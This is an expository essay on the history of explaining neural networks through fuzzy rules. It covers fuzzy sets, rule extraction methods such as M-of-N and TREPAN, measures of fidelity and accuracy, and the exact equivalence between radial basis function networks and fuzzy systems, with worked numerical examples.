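# Explaining neural networks with fuzzy rules, from the 1990s to today's explainable AI

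## Fuzzy sets, fuzzy rules and why a trained network is hard to read

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network can then classify or predict new cases, often well, but it gives no reasons for its answers. During the 1990s, many researchers tried to make up for this by turning trained networks into fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules that use words such as "low" or "large" and whose conditions can be partly true. Some researchers proved that a particular network and a particular set of rules compute the same function. Others settled for rules that agree with the network on most inputs, or built the network from rules. In much of this work, researchers argued that a network equal to a set of fuzzy rules is no longer a black box, meaning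 a device whose inputs and outputs anyone can observe but whose workings are obscure. Whether that follows depends on what fuzzy rules compute and on what people wanted when they asked for an explanation.

### Sets that admit degrees

The mathematics goes back to *Fuzzy Sets* (Zadeh, 1965), in which Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at Berkeley, started from classes without sharp borders. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but the status of starfish and bacteria is unclear, as is that of 10 in the class of numbers "much greater than 1". An ordinary set either includes or excludes each object. A fuzzy set instead has a membership function, which gives each object a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested 0 for the number 1, 0.01 for 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500.

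He described such a list of values as "precise, albeit subjective". The calculation is precise once someone has chosen the function, but someone else could have chosen a different function for the same words, and there is no mathematical way to decide which is right.

A degree of membership is also not a probability. A man who belongs to the class of tall men to degree 0.6 has a definite height, and the 0.6 measures how well the word "tall" describes him. This is why Zadeh insisted that the notion is not at all statistical.

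Zadeh's *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) then attached words to these sets systematically. It introduced the linguistic variable, whose values are expressions like "tall", "not tall" and "very tall" rather than numbers. Zadeh returned to the idea at length in *The concept of a linguistic variable and its application to approximate reasoning* (1975). A linguistic term is one of these expressions together with its fuzzy set on one variable.

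*Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (Lee, 1990), a survey of the field, uses the speed of a car as an example. "Slow" means below about 40 miles per hour, "moderate" means close to 55 and "fast" means above about 70. If straight lines join these points, "slow" applies to degree 1 up to 40 and falls to 0 at 55, while "moderate" rises from 0 at 40 to 1 at 55 and falls back to 0 at 70. A car at 46 miles per hour is then slow to degree 0.6, moderate to degree 0.4 and fast to degree 0. Together, the fuzzy sets that divide up the range of one variable form its partition, and neighbouring sets normally overlap, as these do.

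### What a fuzzy rule computes

A fuzzy rule is an if-then rule whose conditions are linguistic terms. Take a cruise control that sets the throttle, in percent, from the speed of the car and the slope of the road, with these two rules:

- If the speed is slow and the slope is gentle, then the throttle is 30.
- If the speed is slow and the slope is steep, then the throttle is 80.

The car does 46 miles per hour, so "slow" holds to degree 0.6. Suppose the road is gentle to degree 0.8 and steep to degree 0.2. Applying the rules requires a meaning for "and". Zadeh defined the intersection of two fuzzy sets by the minimum, the smaller of the two degrees, and listed their product as another way to combine them. The two methods agree on ordinary sets, where every degree is 0 or 1, but differ for degrees in between. The degree to which all of a rule's conditions are met together is called its firing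 strength. With the minimum, the first rule has a firing strength of 0.6 and the second 0.2; with the product, the strengths are 0.48 and 0.12. The difference grows quickly as rules gain conditions. Nine conditions that each hold to degree 0.8 give a firing strength of 0.8 with the minimum and about 0.13 with the product.

Both rules fire but give different throttle settings, so the rule base (the set of rules that together compute an output) must combine them. Three methods for combining them recur in the literature.

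The simplest is to multiply each conclusion by its firing strength and add up. With firing strengths f₁, f₂, … and conclusions c₁, c₂, …, the output is

y = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …

which for the cruise control comes to 0.6 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 = 34. A rule base that works like this is an additive fuzzy system.

A Takagi-Sugeno system, after the Japanese engineers Takagi and Sugeno, divides that sum by the total firing strength, so that the output is a weighted average:

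y = (f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + …) / (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here the average is 34 / 0.8 = 42.5. An average always stays between the smallest and largest conclusions, but the additive system's sum can fall outside that range. If both rules fired at 0.9, the sum would give a throttle of 99. The conclusion of a Takagi-Sugeno rule may also be a linear formula in the inputs. For example, the first rule could read "then the throttle is 7 plus half the speed", which at 46 miles per hour gives 30 again.

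The oldest of the three designs is the Mamdani system, in which the conclusions are fuzzy sets ("then the throttle is low"). Mamdani and Assilian (1999), in *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller*, a reprint of their 1975 paper, used fuzzy logic to turn a human operator's rules of thumb into an automatic controller for a model steam engine. They had set out to study how a person might interact with a learning controller, and found that the strategy they had built from words alone worked far better than they expected. In a common version of the method, each rule's conclusion set is cut off at the height of the rule's firing strength, the clipped shapes are overlaid, and the output is the centre of gravity of the combined shape. For example, suppose "low throttle" is a triangle from 10 to 50 with its peak at 30, and "high throttle" is a triangle from 60 to 100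 with its peak at 80. If their rules fire at strengths of 0.6 and 0.2 respectively, the clipped areas are in the ratio 7 to 3, and the centre of gravity is at 45.

So the same two rules, applied to the same car on the same road, give 34, 42.5 or 45, depending on the arithmetic that joins them. Using the product for "and" changes the first two figures to 24 and 40. The wording of the rules is the same in every case, so anyone who wants to predict the output has to know the arithmetic as well as the words. This matters when a set of rules is offered as an explanation of something else.

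Fuzzy control spread during the 1980s to cement kilns, trains and lifts, mostly using rules that engineers wrote from experienced operators' knowledge. Lee noted that there was no systematic procedure for designing a fuzzy controller, so the designer had to choose the partition, the rules, the meaning of "and" and the method of merging. Neural networks, which learn from data, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. This partly explains why so many people tried to combine the two.

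### What a network computes

Most of the networks in this story have one hidden layer. The inputs x₁, …, xₙ (measurements of a flower, say) go to a number of hidden units, and each hidden unit j adds them up with its own weights and passes the total through a fixed curve:

zⱼ = σ(bⱼ + wⱼ₁x₁ + … + wⱼₙxₙ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The curve σ is the logistic function. It rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes 0.5 where the total is zero. The constant bⱼ, the bias, shifts the point at which the unit switches on. The output then adds up the hidden units with a second set of weights:

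y = c + v₁z₁ + … + vₕzₕ

A network that sorts cases into classes usually has one such output for each class, and the largest output wins.

That is the whole function, so anyone with the weights could recompute an answer by hand. Problems arise when one tries to read a weight as a reason, as in "this weight is large and positive, so this measurement counts in favour".

A very small network is enough to show it. Give it two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

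z₁ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

z₂ = σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

y = z₁ − z₂

Both weights on x₁ are +10. Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 lifts the output from about 0.01 to 0.99 when x₂ is 0, but lowers it from 0.99 to 0.01 when x₂ is 1. Whether x₁ raises or lowers the output depends on x₂, and no single weight shows which, because each hidden unit adds the two weighted inputs together before applying the curve.

The signs of the weights are no more reliable. Since σ(t) = 1 − σ(−t), we can flip the signs of the first unit's weights and bias, flip the sign of its contribution to the output, and add 1 to the output's constant. The network still computes the same function, but the weights on x₁ are now −10 and +10.

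With two units, a careful reader can still work out what the network does. The first unit switches on if at least one input is 1 and the second only if both are, so the output means "exactly one". Larger networks are rarely this easy to interpret. A hidden unit in a medical network might add 0.7 times a patient's age to −1.3 times a blood value, and so on for every input, and physicians have no name for the total. Nothing in training requires each unit to have a separate function, either. Thrun, who worked on rule extraction in the 1990s, pointed out that where a network's internal representation is distributed, single hidden units typically do not stand for clear logical entities. What the network has learned about a case is encoded in a pattern across many units, and each of these units is also part of the patterns for other cases.

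All of these problems get worse as a network grows. A network with four inputs, five hidden units and three outputs has 43 weights and biases. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik trained a network to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA that mark where the reading of a gene begins. That network had about 3,000 links, even though the strands were only 57 bases long.

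### What counted as an explanation around 1990

The standard came from expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. One well-known system, MYCIN, advised physicians on bacterial infections. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter revised from a 1977 paper, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that both experts and laypeople would more readily accept such a program if it could explain its actions. They also described how MYCIN did this.

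In one sample session, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to determine the category of the organism, and the rule it is trying, rule 37. It lists the conditions already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) and the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism is one of the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again displays the rule one level up, which needs the category. The command HOW shows where an established finding came from. The finding about oxygen came from rule 27, while the physician had entered the gram stain earlier. The program could give these explanations because it kept a tree of every goal it had pursued and every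 rule it had tried, with the reason for each failure.

An explanation was a trace of the rules used. Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough provided that their content adequately shows why the program acted as it did. MYCIN had a fair chance of meeting this condition, since specialists had supplied its rules in the vocabulary of their own field, and the program displayed the same rules it had used to produce its advice. MYCIN could describe its actions and report the facts it held, but it could offer nothing more to a physician who doubted rule 37 itself.

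In a neural network, by contrast, the weights produce the answer, so a complete trace is always available, but that trace isn't expressed in terms people use.

Stephen Gallant's article "Connectionist Expert Systems" (1988) extended the demand for explanations to neural networks. He proposed training a network on examples and using it as the knowledge base of an expert system, which would spare the builders the slow and expensive work of extracting rules from a human expert. His program MACIE could reason from partial information, request the facts it still needed, and justify its conclusions. In a companion paper, "Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy" (1987), he remarked that it was amusing to see the program justify its conclusions with if-then rules when its knowledge base contained no rules.

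A small example from that paper makes the remark clearer. Each of three possible conclusions gets a score, and the one with the highest score is chosen. Each input is +1 if true and −1 if false.

| Conclusion | Constant | V1 | V2 | V3 | Score with only V2 known (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| G2 | −2 | 2 | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| G3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −4 | 4 |

G3 leads G2 by 7 points. The two unknown inputs have nearly the same weights for both, so they can shift the gap by no more than 2, and G2 is ruled out. The program next requests V3, the unknown input whose weights for G1 and G3 differ most. If V3 is true, G1 wins whatever the value of V1. The rule "if V2 and V3 are true, then G1" is therefore correct for this network without exception. But it was derived from the arithmetic afterwards, and the program never ran it, whereas MYCIN did run its rule 37.

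Gallant tried the method on an invented lemonade factory with eight unreliable gauges and nine possible diagnoses, one of them "all systems operating correctly". The trained network earned about 810 points out of 1,000 on noisy test cases, against 513 for always giving the most frequent answer. He also printed its weights, which show that even in a network without hidden units, weights can't always be taken at face value. Every input is a warning, so one would expect each to count against "all systems operating correctly". Seven of the eight do, but the gauge on the power line to the lemon squeezer has a weight of +1, so a warning there slightly raises the score for that diagnosis. This isn't a defect in itself, because only the differences between the nine scores decide the outcome, but the weight makes no sense as a reason for the diagnosis.

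The factory network had a single layer of weights, but the same complaint became common about networks with hidden layers. Towell and Shavlik wrote that it is "all but impossible" to determine why a trained network makes a particular decision. As a result, they said, users find it hard to trust such a network with a real problem, and nobody can apply what it has learned to a related one. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, called the models that networks learn "notoriously difficult to understand".

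Fuzzy rules looked like a promising answer, partly because the formulas are similar. A hidden unit's output varies smoothly from 0 to 1, as a degree of membership does. The network's output is a sum of weighted contributions, exactly as in an additive fuzzy system, and several authors later proved the two equal. Fuzzy rules are also expressed in words, which raised the hope of recovering something like MYCIN's trace. How good the rules are is a separate question, which depends on how closely they follow the network and whether a person can understand them.

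### Two data sets that recur

Much of the testing in this literature used the same two small datasets. The iris data, which the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936, give the length and width of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers, 50 from each of three species. The task is to identify the species. The Wisconsin breast cancer data describe roughly 700 samples of breast tissue by nine features of the cells, such as clump thickness and uniformity of size, each rated from 1 to 10. The task is to tell benign samples from malignant ones.

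With three linguistic terms per variable, such as "small", "medium" and "large", there are 81 combinations of terms for iris and 19,683 for the breast cancer data, which is too many for a method that writes a rule for every combination. Neither problem is hard to classify, though. A couple of cut-off points for petal measurements sort nearly all the irises correctly, so a high score on iris is weak evidence that a method could explain a network complex enough to need it.

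## What rule extraction is and how extracted rules are judged

Rule extraction means deriving rules from a trained neural network. The rules form a second model that a person can read and that ideally gives nearly the same answers as the network. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) dates the first method to 1988 and describes a surge of papers in the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival.

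Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) argued in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some form of explanation. Their classification of extraction methods is the standard one. It covers the kind of rules a method produces, the quality of those rules, how much computation the method needs and whether it requires a special network or training procedure. Later surveys mostly sort methods by a further criterion, how much of the network's internal structure they use.

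Decompositional extraction examines the network's individual units and weights. It finds the conditions under which each hidden and output unit switches on, then combines these conditions into rules from inputs to outputs. Pedagogical extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Andrews and his co-authors called methods that mix the two "eclectic". These methods examine the units, for instance to find out which inputs matter, but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

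For the small "exactly one" network described earlier, a decompositional method would give the conditions that switch on each of the two hidden units, and a rule that the output is high if the first is on and the second is off. A pedagogical method would run the network on the four possible inputs and give the rule that the output is high if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, or the other way round. Both descriptions are correct, but the second doesn't explain how the network gets its answer, and a quite different network with the same answers would have produced the same rules.

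### Four measures of quality

The 1995 survey judges extracted rules by accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Accuracy is how often the rules give the correct answer on new cases. Fidelity is how often they give the same answer as the network. It is easy to run these two together, because a good network is usually right and rules that follow it are then usually right too. They come apart where the network makes mistakes. Here are five invented tissue samples, with a network that gets two of them wrong:

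| Sample | Truth | Network | Rule set A | Rule set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 2 | benign | benign | benign | benign |
| 3 | malignant | malignant | malignant | malignant |
| 4 | malignant | benign | benign | malignant |
| 5 | benign | malignant | malignant | benign |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Fidelity | | | 100% | 60% |

Rule set B is the better classifier, so a hospital that only wants diagnoses should use it instead of the network. But a hospital that already runs the network and wants to know whether it is safe needs rule set A. Those rules copy the network's mistake on sample 4, so a pathologist who reads them might notice that the network overlooks a certain kind of tumour. Rule set B would give a sensible reason for classifying the sample as malignant, but the network did not classify it that way.

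An extraction method is consistent if the rules it derives after different training runs classify new cases alike. Networks normally start from random weights, so two networks trained on the same data can end up with different weights and disagree on some new cases. Consistency can conflict with fidelity, because if two networks disagree about a sample, rules with perfect fidelity to each must also disagree.

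Comprehensibility is the hardest of the four criteria to define. In practice, researchers count rules and conditions, assuming that a shorter rule set is easier to understand. Fuzzy rule bases need further measures, since their linguistic terms can also be hard to tell apart. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of cases that the rules cover.

### Reading the weights: M-of-N rules

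Towell and Shavlik (1993) introduced the decompositional method that other researchers used as a benchmark in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*. It starts with a network that their program KBANN builds from a specialist's rules, which may be incomplete or partly wrong. The conditions and conclusions become units, the links that represent the rules get heavy weights, and the remaining links get light ones. Training then corrects the weights, and extraction turns the trained network back into rules. Since the hidden units began as named concepts, the extracted rules can reuse the names, provided that training has not changed what the units respond to. Towell and Shavlik found that the units' meanings were usually quite stable.

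They also assumed that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off. A unit then works like a set of scales. Take one with three inputs, each 0 or 1, a weight of 4 on each input and a threshold of 6 (a bias of −6 in the earlier formula). One active input brings the total to 4, which is too little. Two bring it to 8 and three to 12. So the unit obeys a single rule:

- If at least 2 of {A, B, C} are true, then the unit is on.

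This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 2 and N = 3. Earlier decompositional methods, which Towell and Shavlik grouped under the name SUBSET, searched for every combination of inputs that is enough to switch the unit on, and would have produced three rules here (A and B, A and C, B and C). A 5-of-10 rule corresponds to 252 combinations of five conditions. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) bases its measure of complexity on the number of conditions in the written-out version, which is 6 for 2-of-3 and 1,260 for 5-of-10. This seems to overstate how much harder the larger rule is to read, because "any five of these ten" is not two hundred times harder to grasp than "any two of these three".

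Real weights never come out exactly equal. Suppose training leaves five links with weights of 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 0.3 and 0.5, again with a threshold of 6. The method proceeds as follows:

1. It groups similar weights, merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. Here that gives three heavy links and two light ones.
2. It replaces each weight by its group's average, so the heavy links all get 4.0 and the light ones 0.4.
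3. It deletes groups that make no difference. The two light links add at most 0.8, which cannot lift a total of 4 above 6 and is not needed once the total is 8.
4. It retrains the thresholds with the weights held fixed, because the earlier steps may have shifted the point at which units switch on.
5. It writes each unit as a rule, in which a weighted count of true conditions must exceed the threshold.
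6. It simplifies this to a plain "M of N" where it can. If that would take more than five rules, the weighted version stays.

The assumption that units are either on or off is only approximately true, even in the simple example. With two active inputs, the total is 2 above the threshold and the logistic curve gives 0.88; with one, it gives 0.12. Towell and Shavlik therefore made the curve at least five times steeper during step 4, which brings these values within 0.0001 of 1 and 0. The rules describe this altered network, so how well they describe the original must be checked separately.

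Step 3 can introduce errors too. If the unit had seven light links of 0.4 instead of two, they would add 2.8 when all were active, and a single heavy input would then be enough to switch the unit on. The method also deletes any group that no training example needs. If no training example has enough of the light inputs on, the rule "at least 2 of {A, B, C}" fits all the training data but fails on new cases that do. Towell and Shavlik acknowledged that many light links acting together are a common source of disagreement between the rules and the network, and that only an exact copy of a unit and its links would avoid it.

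They tested the method on two problems from molecular biology, repeating tenfold cross-validation ten times (each round holds back a tenth of the examples for testing). The first problem was to recognise promoters, using 53 promoters and 53 other stretches of DNA. The textbook rules they started from recognised none of the promoters because the rules required exact matches, which are rare in real DNA. The second problem was to recognise splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts surplus material out of a gene's RNA copy, using 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples.

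On promoters, the M-of-N rules did not differ significantly from the networks in accuracy and were significantly more accurate than every rival, including C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. On splice junctions, C4.5 did as well as the networks and the M-of-N rules, so extracting rules from a network brought no gain in accuracy there. SUBSET did much worse than the networks on both, and needed 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions.

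The fidelity figures are more revealing, though Towell and Shavlik took them from the training examples, which flatter any method:

| M-of-N rules | Overall agreement with the network | Agreement where the network was right | Agreement where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(One of the promoter figures must be slightly off, since the overall rate cannot exceed both of its parts.) Overall agreement is high because the networks were nearly always right on these examples. Where they were wrong, the rules usually gave a different answer, as rule set B does. Towell and Shavlik saw this as an advantage, because deleting light links removes accidental patterns that the network has picked up from its training data. In some tests the rules even outperformed the network. But these rules will rarely help someone who wants to know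 why the network made a particular mistake.

The promoter network has about 3,000 links, and nine rules were extracted from it. One requires at least three of five particular DNA letters near position −37. Five of the nine are still weighted sums. One of these adds 3.8 times the matches with one pattern to 3.0 times the matches with a second, subtracts 3.0 times the matches with a third, and requires the result to exceed 10. Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", but they could still learn something of scientific interest from them. The textbook rules included conditions on the twist of the DNA helix, and the trained network no longer used any of these.

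### Querying the network: TREPAN

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), is the best-known pedagogical method. It treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem whose target is the network's behaviour. The output is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads from a root to a class.

When a program learns a tree from data, each question divides the examples, so the questions near the bottom are chosen using very few of them. TREPAN can avoid this problem because the network will classify any input. To choose a question deep in the tree, TREPAN generates new cases that satisfy all the answers leading to that point, has the network classify each one, and picks the question that best separates the classes. In the published tests, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated combined,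 for every question. A question can be a single condition or an M-of-N expression, which TREPAN builds greedily from the best single condition.

TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. For each unfinished branch n it computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 0.9 scores 0.04. One with only 10% of the cases but a fidelity of 0.5 scores 0.05, so it comes first. Growth stops at a size limit, or earlier if the remaining branches almost certainly contain a single class.

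TREPAN's invented cases can be unrealistic because it draws each feature from its own distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions of the branch, without accounting for correlations between features. In a medical data set, it could combine a child's age with an elderly patient's blood pressure. The network will classify such a case, but its output may be arbitrary, and part of the tree may then describe network behaviour that no real patient's data would trigger.

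Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart disease (303 patients), a larger promoter set (468 examples), protein-coding regions in DNA (20,000 examples) and the party of members of the US Congress, predicted from their votes (435 members). They measured both accuracy and fidelity on examples held back from training. The last column of this table follows from their figures by arithmetic:

| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Network mistakes that TREPAN repeats |
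|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | about 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | about 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | about 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | about 83% |

With two classes, the tree and the network disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. On heart disease, the network errs on 15.5% of patients and the tree on 18.2%, and they disagree on 5.9%. Subtracting the disagreements from the sum of the two error rates leaves 27.8%, which counts every shared mistake twice. The shared mistakes therefore come to 13.9% of patients, or nine-tenths of the network's errors, so a cardiologist could hope to learn where the network goes wrong by reading the tree. On promoters, the tree repeats only two-fifths of the network's errors and adds more new ones than it repeats, even though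 its fidelity is 85.7%.

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of C4.5 on all four data sets, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They were also small. For protein coding, TREPAN needed 10 questions and C4.5 needed 155. Some of this difference arises because TREPAN can combine several conditions in one question. Counted by conditions, the figures were 36 and 155. On promoters, TREPAN used more conditions than C4.5, with averages of 23.8 and 11.2. Craven and Shavlik used these counts because they considered comprehensibility "problematic to measure", and they did not test whether anyone understood the trees.

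TREPAN uses only a classifier's predictions, so it works on any classifier, including those that are not neural networks. This generality made it a natural starting point for other methods, including a later version with fuzzy questions.

### What no extraction method can guarantee

All of this evidence is empirical, showing that a method did well on certain networks and data. In *The truth will come to light* (1998), an update of the 1995 survey, Tickle, Andrews and colleagues called the field's results "a disparate collection" and asked for a consistent theory. Part of such a theory is computational complexity, the study of how the time needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Golea, a co-author of the update, had already studied this in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996).

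The most basic task is to check whether a given rule holds for a given network without exception. The breast cancer data has nine features rated from 1 to 10, which gives a billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. A strand of 57 DNA letters has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible sequences, which is too many to try, so a method would have to reason about the network as a whole. Wurm (2025) shows in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* why no such method is likely to be fast in every case.

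The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Wurm constructs a network, about the same size as the puzzle, whose output can reach 1 only if every condition is met. The rule "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast way to check rules on all networks would therefore also be a fast way to settle all such puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The checking problem is co-NP-complete. Wurm proves this for networks of ReLU units (which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise), and the result applies to both plain if-then rules and M-of-N rules.

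Finding the best explanation of a single answer can be just as hard. For a network with yes-or-no inputs, one such explanation is the smallest set of a case's active features that still produces the same class when all the others are switched off. Finding that set is NP-hard, according to *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021). The same is true for random forests and boosted trees, which are large collections of decision trees.

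Unless that widespread belief is wrong, these theorems rule out a method that is fast, exact and applicable to every network. They concern the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easy to check. Approximate guarantees are also still possible. If extracted rules agree with the network on 300 randomly drawn cases, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of cases drawn the same way. That may be good enough for choosing between rule sets, but it gives little assurance of safety if the dangerous cases are among those where the rules and the network disagree.

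### Why use fuzzy rules at all?

M-of-N and TREPAN both produce crisp rules, whose conditions are either true or false. Such rules suit DNA, where each position holds one of four letters. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that most methods must first divide continuous inputs into intervals. The argument for fuzzy rules starts with this division.

Suppose a network separates two species of iris by petal length x alone, in centimetres, and its output for the longer-petalled species is σ(3(x − 4.85)). The output is 0.46 for a petal of 4.8 cm and 0.54 for one of 4.9 cm. These lengths differ by about the error of a ruler, and the network gives them nearly the same output. The crisp rule "if the petal is longer than 4.85 cm, then the output is 1, otherwise 0" gives 0 for the first flower and 1 for the second. A membership function for the linguistic term "long" could instead rise in a straight line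 from 0 at 4 cm to 1 at 5.7 cm. It would give 0.47 and 0.53 for the two flowers and stay within about 0.07 of the network's output over the whole range. Crisp rules would need about ten intervals of petal length, each with its own output, to stay within 0.05 of a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

The usual measure of fidelity does not capture the fuzzy rule's advantage, because it counts only whether the rules and the network choose the same class, and both the crisp rule and the fuzzy one do so for practically every flower. The advantage shows when the output itself matters, as a throttle setting does, when a reader wants to know which decisions were close, or when several measurements can make up for one another. For example, suppose the output is half the degree to which the petal is long plus half the degree to which it is wide, with 0.5 as the dividing line. A flower that is long to degree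 1 and wide to degree 0.33 scores 0.67 and passes. A crisp rule that requires both a long and a wide petal would reject it, and further crisp rules would be needed to approximate the dividing line in steps.

Fuzzy rules also appeal because they use words. Averkin and Yaryshev (2020), in *Rules Acquisition from Classic, Deep and Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, describe them as a more understandable language for the knowledge in a network. This is plausible for "the petal is long", but less so when the reader has to know that a petal starts to count as long at 4 cm and fully counts as long at 5.7 cm.

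Defenders of crisp rules can reply that theirs are easier to check. Anyone with a ruler can tell whether a petal is longer than 4.85 cm, and a single flower that meets the rule's condition but gets a different answer from the network refutes the rule. A program can sometimes prove a crisp rule for all inputs at once. In the unit with three weights of 4, suppose A and B lie anywhere between 0.9 and 1 and C anywhere between 0 and 1. The total is then at least 7.2, which is above the threshold of 6, so the rule has no exceptions. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* carries such intervals through the network layer by layer. This makes the calculation fast, but it also means the method sometimes fails to confirm a true rule.

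It is less clear what would refute the fuzzy rule "if the petal is long, then the output is high". For a petal of 4.9 cm, the rule fires at 0.53, and the prediction also depends on the other rules. One can still compare the output of the whole rule base with the network's, but that reveals little about any single rule. To include fuzzy rules in his analysis, Wurm first had to reinterpret them as statements about direction, such as "if the petal gets longer, the output does not fall". Such a statement is either true or false of a network, and checking it is as hard as checking a crisp rule. But the rule about long petals then holds for any network whose output rises with petal length, whether the rise comes at 2 cm or at 6 cm, and the membership function doesn't affect the test.

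## How a neural network can be rewritten exactly as fuzzy rules

For certain neural networks, one can rearrange the network's formula into that of a fuzzy rule base that gives the same output for every input. Extracted rules, by contrast, usually disagree with the network on some inputs. *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* (Jang and Sun, 1993) gives an exact translation for networks of radial basis units, and *Are artificial neural networks black boxes?* (Benítez, Castro and Requena, 1997) gives one for the logistic networks described earlier. Neither translation needs any data, since both start from a finished network and rename its parts.

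### Radial basis units

A radial basis unit measures a distance where a logistic unit adds up weighted inputs. Each unit has a centre, which is a point in the space of inputs, and it responds most strongly there. With two inputs, a centre at (c₁, c₂) and a width s, the usual response is

r = exp(−[(x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)²] / s²)

which is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the same response is

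r = exp(−(x₁ − c₁)² / s²) × exp(−(x₂ − c₂)² / s²)

Each factor depends on a single input, lies between 0 and 1, and peaks at the centre, so it can serve as the membership function of a linguistic term such as "about c₁". This bell-shaped curve is called a Gaussian membership function. If "and" is defined as multiplication, the product of the two factors is the firing strength of a rule with two conditions.

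Take a controller that sets the speed of a fan from the temperature and humidity of a room. One of its units has its centre at 30 °C and 40% humidity, a width of 10 and an output weight of 60. In a room at 35 °C and 50%, the squared distance is 25 + 100 = 125, so the unit responds with exp(−1.25) = 0.287. The matching rule is:

- If the temperature is about 30 °C and the humidity is about 40%, then the fan speed is 60.

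The rule's two conditions hold to degrees 0.779 and 0.368, and their product is again 0.287. The unit's output weight becomes the rule's conclusion. Rewriting every unit this way turns the whole network into a rule base.

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, quote the five conditions that Jang and Sun attached to this result:

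1. There are as many rules as radial basis units.
2. Each rule concludes with a constant.
3. The membership functions within each rule are Gaussian and have the same width.
4. "And" means the product.
5. The network and the rule base combine their parts in the same way, either by a weighted sum or by a weighted average.

A network that takes the sum equals an additive fuzzy system, and one that takes the average equals a Takagi-Sugeno system. Jang and Sun later noted in their survey *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control* that the average takes more computation but interpolates well where two units overlap.

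The third condition is awkward because the unit's formula has only one width. A width of 10 has to mean both ten degrees and ten percentage points of humidity, which few designers of a fan controller would choose. *Radial Basis Function Artificial Neural Networks and Fuzzy Logic* (Steele and Godjevac, 1998) removed the restriction by letting each unit rescale each input before measuring the distance, so that every linguistic term can have its own width. This makes training harder. If the centres and widths are fixed, solving a system of linear equations gives the output weights, but this method cannot find the new scaling factors because they are inside the exponential.

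### Rules that come apart in training

Jang and Sun wanted each field to be able to use the other's discoveries, such as learning methods, and explaining networks was not their main aim. Jang's neuro-fuzzy system ANFIS, described in a later section, grew out of the same line of work. However, training causes a problem for anyone who wants to read the rules, and the five conditions do not prevent it.

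Andersen and colleagues showed how training can split one linguistic term into several, using a small rule base with two inputs, two terms for each input and four rules. In a fan controller, the terms could be "warm" and "hot" for temperature and "dry" and "humid" for humidity. "Hot" then appears in two rules, one for hot and dry rooms and one for hot and humid rooms. Translating the rules into a network gives four units whose centres form a rectangle, and the two "hot" units have the same temperature coordinate, say 30 °C. But the network stores that coordinate twice, and training can change each copy separately, for example moving one to 28.6 °C and the other to 32.1 °C. Translating the network back into rules then gives eight linguistic terms instead of four, including two definitions of "hot". Andersen and colleagues remarked that people would generally consider this confusing.

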